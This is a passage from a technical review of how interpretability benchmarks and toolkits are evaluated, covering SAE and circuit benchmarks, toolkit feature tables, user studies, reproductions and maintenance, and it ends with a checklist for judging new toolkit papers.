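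The methods may not fully explain the low country scores. A city's country determines its continent, so the test requires the model to place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. If the model works out the continent from the country, even a perfect method must fail. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable and regard this as information about how the model organises knowledge. In practice, it is hard to tell whether an attribute is inseparable or the method is weak. Continents may also score higher because there are so few of them.

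The non-linear version needs more checking because, as Arad and colleagues warn, a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. One check could be to run the same training on a model with random weights. Even a reliable RAVEL score shows only that the swapped activations control which country the model names. It doesn't show that they store the country, just as a successful edit far from the traced layer doesn't show that the fact is stored where the edit was made.

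### SAEBench and dictionaries with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model either. *SAEBench* (2025) therefore scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with several indirect tests, such as whether a few features are enough to identify a text's language. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the tests. He ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

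| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on up to five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

One test removes the features linked to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that category gets worse by more than classifiers for other categories do. Scores of 0.09 and 0.16 on this test could come from equally good sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The spurious correlation removal test starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much removing the relevant features reduces the bias.

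When these two tests removed 500 features, scores fell the longer the SAEs were trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin advises against using either test. The probes on 113 datasets were the most reliable test, but even they did not reliably distinguish versions of the same design. Among similar SAEs, only seven of 34 measures could be used to tell versions apart with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction.

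A measure can be consistent and still have little to do with true features, so Chanin also used artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations by adding up known directions, 16,384 in the standard version. Researchers can compare each direction an SAE learns with the real ones and check whether each feature fires at the right times. On this data, spurious correlation removal gave worse SAEs higher scores when it removed many features.

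Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that one type of SAE improved its reconstructions by using noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. Good reconstruction of the activation at "Needle" is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features for the Space Needle.

### LMEnt: knowing what a model has read

When Llama 2 completes "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple", outsiders can't easily check whether it learned this fact from its training data or guessed it from the name. To make such checks possible, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 smaller models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia and marked where the text mentions each entity, even indirectly. A search for the Buffalo Bills therefore finds passages that call them "the team" and skips those about the city of Buffalo.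 At least 97% of the passages it returns are relevant, compared with as few as 27% for searches by name.

The group also saved about 4,000 intermediate versions of the models (checkpoints) and recorded which passages each training step used. A researcher could compare a checkpoint from before the first passage that mentions both the Space Needle and Seattle with one from after it. If a method seems to find the stored fact in the earlier checkpoint, the result is probably wrong, though the model might have inferred the city from other passages or the annotations might have missed a mention.

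LMEnt can't confirm that a method found the right layer or neurons, because the training text shows what the model had a chance to learn but not where the model stored it. Comparing weights from before and after the model trained on a passage doesn't solve this, because checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the model also trains on about 33 million tokens of other text between them.

The models also answer relatively few factual questions correctly. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the suite's overall accuracy is 7.4%, rising to 66% when the subject and answer often appear together in the training text. These results are close to Pythia 1.4B's 8.7% and 67%, but they leave researchers few rare facts to study.

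So far, the suite has contributed mainly to the study of learning. Gottesman and colleagues found that models both learn and forget frequent facts more than rare ones, and learn better from passages that name the entity explicitly. A fact linking two entities that often appear together is also harder to override by stating a new one in the prompt. Someone comparing editing methods might therefore want to test them on facts of similar frequency, since an editor could otherwise look better only because its test facts were rarer.

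### When a better score selects a worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness would select the better of two circuits of equal size. They ran each circuit on new prompts, with the rest of the model set to values from other prompts, and counted how often it gave the full model's answer. (For the task of completing a later year, they counted valid years instead.) If one circuit matched the full model on 95% of prompts and another on 90%, but the second had the higher faithfulness score, they called the pair misranked.

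They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with hand-found circuits, including IOI. For the four tasks, they compared circuits found by the same method. The table shows how often faithfulness chose the worse one, with the average loss in percentage points in brackets:

| Method | Outside values from other prompts | Outside values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
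| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

When the replacement values come from other prompts, the losses are small, so most of these mistakes are between circuits of similar quality. This probably also explains EAP-IG's high rate, since its circuits for IOI and the later-year task averaged over 98% and so differed little. The results from setting values to zero are more worrying. When the group made circuits for the later-year task by swapping components in and out of the known one, then used faithfulness with zeros to choose between them, they got the worse circuit in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

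Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered inputs. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit may score well because it still works on those unusual inputs. To test this, they restored some of the normal signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the correction also worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so it would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

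The group's own standard measures how often a circuit's answers match the full model's. Several circuits can give the same answers, so this standard doesn't identify mechanisms either, as the group acknowledges. In their InterpBench results, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuit of the same size did, on all ten models. In one model, the figures were 100% for EAP-IG's circuits and 97.8% for the known one, so someone choosing by this standard would sometimes reject the correct circuit.

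### From constructed models to ordinary ones

The main argument for constructed tests is that they are easy. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task has little chance of finding one in a large model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue the same for artificial features, and add that their data reproduces known problems of SAEs on real models. Geng and colleagues' results also suggest that ordinary models are harder. When the values outside a discovered circuit came from other prompts, the misranking rate was 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on the tasks with hand-found circuits, though the tasks differed as well as the models.

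This argument fails if the way the test models were built causes the difficulty. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench, where gradients are unusually small, but came close to EAP-IG on MIB's ordinary models. Rejecting EAP because of its InterpBench results would therefore have been premature.

Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence that a method will work on language models. InterpBench models resemble naturally trained ones in their weight distributions and in how ACDC performs on them, but those naturally trained models were small networks trained on the same simple tasks, not language models. The training also penalises any component outside the circuit that affects the answer, so an InterpBench model is unlikely to have anything like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A method that misses redundant components could therefore still get a perfect score.

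InterpBench is also a limited test of methods for locating factual knowledge, because its programs calculate their answers from the input, while recalling where the Space Needle stands requires information from the weights. A closer test could use the same training method to confine a table of invented facts to one chosen MLP, then put a copy in a second MLP. A good locating method should find both copies.

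## How the toolkits themselves are evaluated

A method that finds both copies of a planted fact is still of little use if the software implements it wrongly or users misread the output. Benchmarks such as InterpBench and MIB compare methods, so they provide little evidence about the software. Most of that evidence comes from developers' papers on their own toolkits, and it ranges from feature tables and worked examples to user ratings and reproductions of earlier findings.

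### Feature tables

Three of the toolkits covered so far come with a table that compares them with other software.

| Toolkit | Criteria | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Know-MRI (2025) | Input formats, internal and external methods, flexibility, extensibility, user-friendliness | LIT, Ecco, LM-Debugger, VISIT, Inseq, LM Transparency Tool |
| CircuitKIT (2026) | Stable discovery algorithms, diagnostics, application modules, custom data | TransformerLens, NNsight, Captum, Auto-Circuit, MIB, InterpBench |
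| Murano (2026) | Recording, attribution, patching, attention, steering, SAEs, probing | TransformerLens, NNsight, pyvene, SAELens, EasyEdit2, nnterp, Neuronpedia |

(VISIT visualises the flow of information through a model, Inseq and Captum score the influence of inputs, and Auto-Circuit finds circuits.)

In each table, the developers' own toolkit is the only one to meet every criterion. This is unsurprising, because developers usually build a toolkit to fill a gap and then choose columns that show the gap. The choice of columns can greatly change how the same library scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues credit TransformerLens with four of Murano's seven operations and say that the other three need extra code or a companion package. Seth and colleagues give TransformerLens zero for discovery, evaluation and applications, although they built CircuitKIT on it and write that users can program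 all three stages with it. Both tables are defensible, since the first counts operations and the second counts ready-made workflows.

Developers can also leave out columns in which their toolkit would do badly. Murano's table has no column for editing weights or finding knowledge neurons, both of which matter for research on facts. CircuitKIT's evaluation column counts only its own six diagnostics. These don't include comparison with a known circuit, so InterpBench, which was made for that comparison, gets only partial credit for a single diagnostic. None of the three toolkits appears in another's table, so the tables don't help a reader choose between them.

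Some entries are wrong. Liu and colleagues define extensibility as the ability to accommodate additional interpretation methods, and they mark LIT as not extensible. But Tenney and colleagues put "Extensible" in the title of their LIT paper and list extensibility among the tool's design principles. They describe "interpreters" as one of LIT's component types and say that users can add their own components. A partial mark might have been fair because some methods need extra code in LIT, but the column allows only a tick or a cross.

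At least three other entries in the same table look wrong:

- LIT supposedly has no external methods, but it includes heatmaps that show how much each input token influenced the prediction.
- Ecco supposedly has no internal methods, but it displays neuron activity and layer-by-layer token rankings.
- The entry for the LM Transparency Tool omits hidden states, although the tool includes the logit lens, which Liu and colleagues themselves class as a hidden-state method.

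All four errors make a competing tool look weaker than it is. They are probably oversights, but a reader can find them only by checking the other tools' papers.

Murano's table is the most careful of the three. It separates documented functions from those that need extra code, gives the date its authors checked the documentation (August 2026), and includes a warning that coverage doesn't measure quality, usability or performance. Independent reviews don't necessarily assess these either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, records whether each method has an open-source implementation but doesn't assess the quality of its sources.

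### Whether the listed functions work

CircuitKIT lists seven application modules, which use a circuit to modify or monitor a model. Seth and colleagues tested three of them, with mixed results. In one test, they removed 30% of Llama 3.2 3B's components and measured how well it still answered yes-or-no questions. When they used IBCircuit to choose the components, the model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy. With EAP-IG, the toolkit's recommended default, it kept 57.1%, hardly more than with random choices (51.9%). Across ten selection methods, those with better patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a correlation of −0.78).

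In another test, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned only the parameters that a circuit marked as important. Averaged over 16 combinations of model and selection method, this was no better than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size. They warn that the pruning figures come from one model, one task and one random seed.

The modules that CircuitKIT's developers didn't test include knowledge editing, the one most relevant to facts. It uses ROME and MEMIT, whose original studies took their statistics on a layer's usual keys from about 100,000 Wikipedia samples. CircuitKIT comes with a small sample that its developers consider adequate only for checking that the code runs, so editing one fact with the default sample may damage other facts in the model.

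Older papers rely more on worked examples. In one, Tenney and colleagues used LIT to investigate why a summarising model had wrongly written that a cricketer was replaced "by former captain". They retrieved the 25 most similar training examples and found "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times. This shows that a user can find a possible explanation with LIT in a few clicks, but confirming it would require something like retraining the model without those examples.

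The claim that the *LM Transparency Tool* is 100 times faster than patching comes from the paper that introduced its underlying method, not from timing the tool itself.

### User ratings

Liu and colleagues asked ten interpretability researchers from outside the project to try Know-MRI and five other toolkits. The researchers used each toolkit however they liked, then rated it out of 5 for input diversity, input flexibility, method diversity and user-friendliness. Liu and colleagues report that Know-MRI did well, but show the scores only in a bar chart with an axis marked from 3 to 5. VISIT is in their feature table but not in the ratings.

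The four dimensions closely match columns in the feature table, so the raters were judging the toolkits by criteria that Know-MRI's developers had chosen. Two of the dimensions, diversity of inputs and diversity of methods, could be measured by counting, without raters. The sample is also so small that if ratings of one toolkit had a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for its average would extend almost 0.6 points either way, more than a quarter of the chart's range.

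More seriously, the study didn't measure task success rates, completion times or mistakes. Someone could find Know-MRI pleasant to use and still wrongly conclude that the neurons at the top of a list store the fact.

### Studies of what users understand

Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested comprehension in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*. ELIA is a web application that analyses the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One page shows which input tokens influenced the output, another compares the prompt with known types of task, and a third traces features through the layers. A second AI model explains each chart in words.

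Eighteen computer science students used all three pages, rated them and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. The study took about an hour. The ratings revealed a specific weakness: the heatmap of input tokens got a median of only 3 out of 5 for ease of use, while one of the charts on the task page got 5 for clarity. (The test that Eidt and Feldhus used to compare the pages assumes that different people rated each one, so its p-value of 0.006 is only a rough guide.)

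In a user study of ELIA with 18 participants, novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which wasn't statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA lowered the barrier for novices, but the questions may just have been easy, since novices missed only about half a question out of nine on average. The study could also easily have missed a real difference, because with so few participants a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant. A control group that saw the charts without the AI explanations would have shown whether the explanations helped.

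An explanation that users understand can still be wrong, so ELIA checks the claims in its explanations against the underlying data. Of 667 claims, 628 passed (94%). The pass rate was lowest for one type of heatmap, where 9 of 68 claims failed. The model that wrote the explanations also judged the less concrete claims, although fixed rules constrained it. The paper's text describes the feature-tracing page's scores as all perfect, but its table shows 11 failures.

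Observing users can reveal problems that scores miss. Before designing *PatchLens*, its developers held a workshop where they watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens in a programming notebook. They treat the workshop as guidance for their design, not as an evaluation of a tool. One student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about general trends in the model's behaviour. Several others had no view on whether to trust such techniques, or said their trust came from talking to the facilitators, not from the output. Ratings collected by a tool's developers could likewise reflect users' trust in the developers rather than in the tool's output.

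*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) addresses a related problem and shows what a stronger study could look like. Researchers randomly assigned 129 undergraduates to one of four formats for displaying an AI's solutions to maths problems. Each student checked ten solutions, and the researchers measured how well the students found errors and how long they took. The researchers excluded four students whose times suggested guessing or distraction.

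A similar study could test tools for locating facts. Researchers could plant a fact in a known part of a small model, randomly assign people to different toolkits and ask them to find it. They would record how often people found the right component, how long it took and how many wrong components they confidently named. The study would be expensive because, if each person did one task, it would need about 90 people per toolkit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%. Giving each person several tasks would reduce that number.

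### Reproducing earlier findings

Another way to show that a toolkit works is to reproduce a published result with it. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with Murano for two studies, one on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and one on how Llama 2 13B represents truth.

| Finding | Original study | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | Three heads | The same three have the strongest effects |
| Negative mover heads, which work against the correct name | Two heads | The same two have the strongest opposite effects |
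| S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries | Effect reported | Expected effect on two of the three name movers |
| Effect of adding a truth direction to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Effect of subtracting it from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The result for the name movers is good evidence that Murano's patching code works. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the chance of picking those three at random is about one in 490,000. A serious bug, such as an error in numbering the layers, would almost certainly have produced a different list.

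The S-inhibition result is less clear. These heads suppress the repeated name, so corrupting their signal should reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The preference fell for two name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the difference between clean and corrupted prompts, but rose by 4.9% for the third. The cause could be the choice of prompts, a difference between the two implementations or a weakness in the original finding. Running the original code on Murano's prompts would help to identify which.

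In the truth study, a direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. An effect of 0.88 means adding this direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's true-or-false scores for false and true statements. These results are close to the originals. But Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared 24 probe accuracies, and the largest difference was 10.53 percentage points. It is hard to judge whether that is a failure, because they used fixed data splits and didn't test how much the results vary with other samples. Choosing an acceptable difference in advance would have made the test clearer.

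A successful reproduction is evidence that the software works, but little evidence that the original finding is right, because a correct implementation of a misleading method will give the same misleading result. Neither of Murano's reproductions involves locating an individual fact, so the causal tracing result that Wu and colleagues reproduced with pyvene is more relevant for judging tools that do this.

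Reproducing a result also requires knowing its settings. In CircuitKIT's main comparison, EAP-IG scores 0.70 on ablation for IOI in GPT-2 small. A sample summary screen in the same paper shows 0.33 for the same model, task, algorithm and level of detail. The screen doesn't give the number of prompts, the random seed or the share of components removed, so readers can't tell from it why the scores differ. CircuitKIT stores the discovery settings in its saved results, so sharing those is safer than sharing a screenshot.

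### Code length

Bayat Makou and colleagues also count statements of code, leaving out imports, comments, printing and shared setup:

| Experiment | Murano | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every attention head | 17 | 35 with NNsight |
| Steering with an SAE feature | 13 | 24 with SAELens |
| Adding a truth direction | 10 | 14 with NNsight |

They warn that these counts don't measure usability or reproducibility, and that they didn't evaluate completion time, error rates, running time, memory use or the effort of adding a new method. The choice of alternative also affects the comparison. Their feature table lists TransformerLens as supporting patching directly, so it would have been a harder comparison than NNsight in the first row.

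Shorter code usually leaves more decisions to the library. By default, Murano's path-patching step lets MLPs respond to the patch and pass on part of its effect. An optional setting holds them fixed to isolate the direct path between two components. Researchers are more likely to notice this choice in the longer version than in the shorter one, where they have to know that the option exists.

### Adoption and upkeep

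Papers usually describe a toolkit at its release, but researchers may depend on it for years. TransformerLens shows how little support a toolkit can have. In 2025, its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, used the crowdfunding site Manifund to ask for $10,000 for two months' work on what became version 3, plus $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him maintain the library for the rest of the year. One supporter commented on the request that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the package, including some from Meta and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Neel Nanda, the library's creator, paid for two months of the work and disclosed that his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had found funding for full-time development.

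Widespread use makes it more likely that somebody will notice a bug, but noticing it can take years. The mismatch between ROME's code and its formula, for example, became known only in 2024, two years after the code's release. Automatic tests can catch some problems much earlier, as nnterp's load-time checks did when Hugging Face changed its output format.

The number of models listed as supported can also make a toolkit seem better maintained than it is. Version 2 supported 200 models, and when Meyer announced the beta of version 3, he described its support for almost 5,000 as hypothetical. A model that loads without an error may still need testing.

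New toolkits also depend on the upkeep of older ones. A change in nnterp, NNsight or Hugging Face's library could break a Murano experiment, and the LM Transparency Tool and CircuitKIT both depend on TransformerLens. NNsight and TransformerLens have both had recent releases (November 2026 and April 2026), which is a good sign, but a release date doesn't show whether an older experiment still runs.

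### A checklist for a new toolkit paper

1. **Criteria.** Who chose the columns of the feature table, and what did they leave out? Check at least one entry for a competing tool against that tool's own documentation.
2. **Tested functions.** Which of the listed functions do the developers test, and do these include the one you need?
3. **Known results.** Does the toolkit reproduce a published finding of the kind you want to study? Look for repeated runs, a stated margin of error and any parts that failed.
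4. **Users.** Did people outside the project complete tasks with known answers, and did a comparison group use another tool? Ratings alone don't show that users reach correct conclusions.
5. **Explanations.** If an AI model writes labels or summaries, can you see the numbers behind them, and how often were they wrong?
6. **Defaults.** What does the short example decide for you? A saved result should record the prompts, token positions, replacement values, random seed and software versions.
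7. **Models.** Which models have the developers tested, as opposed to models that should work in principle?
8. **Upkeep.** When was the last release, do tests run automatically, who pays the maintainer, and which other packages could break the toolkit?
9. **Licence.** Does it allow your intended use, and would it let somebody else take over the code if the developers stopped?
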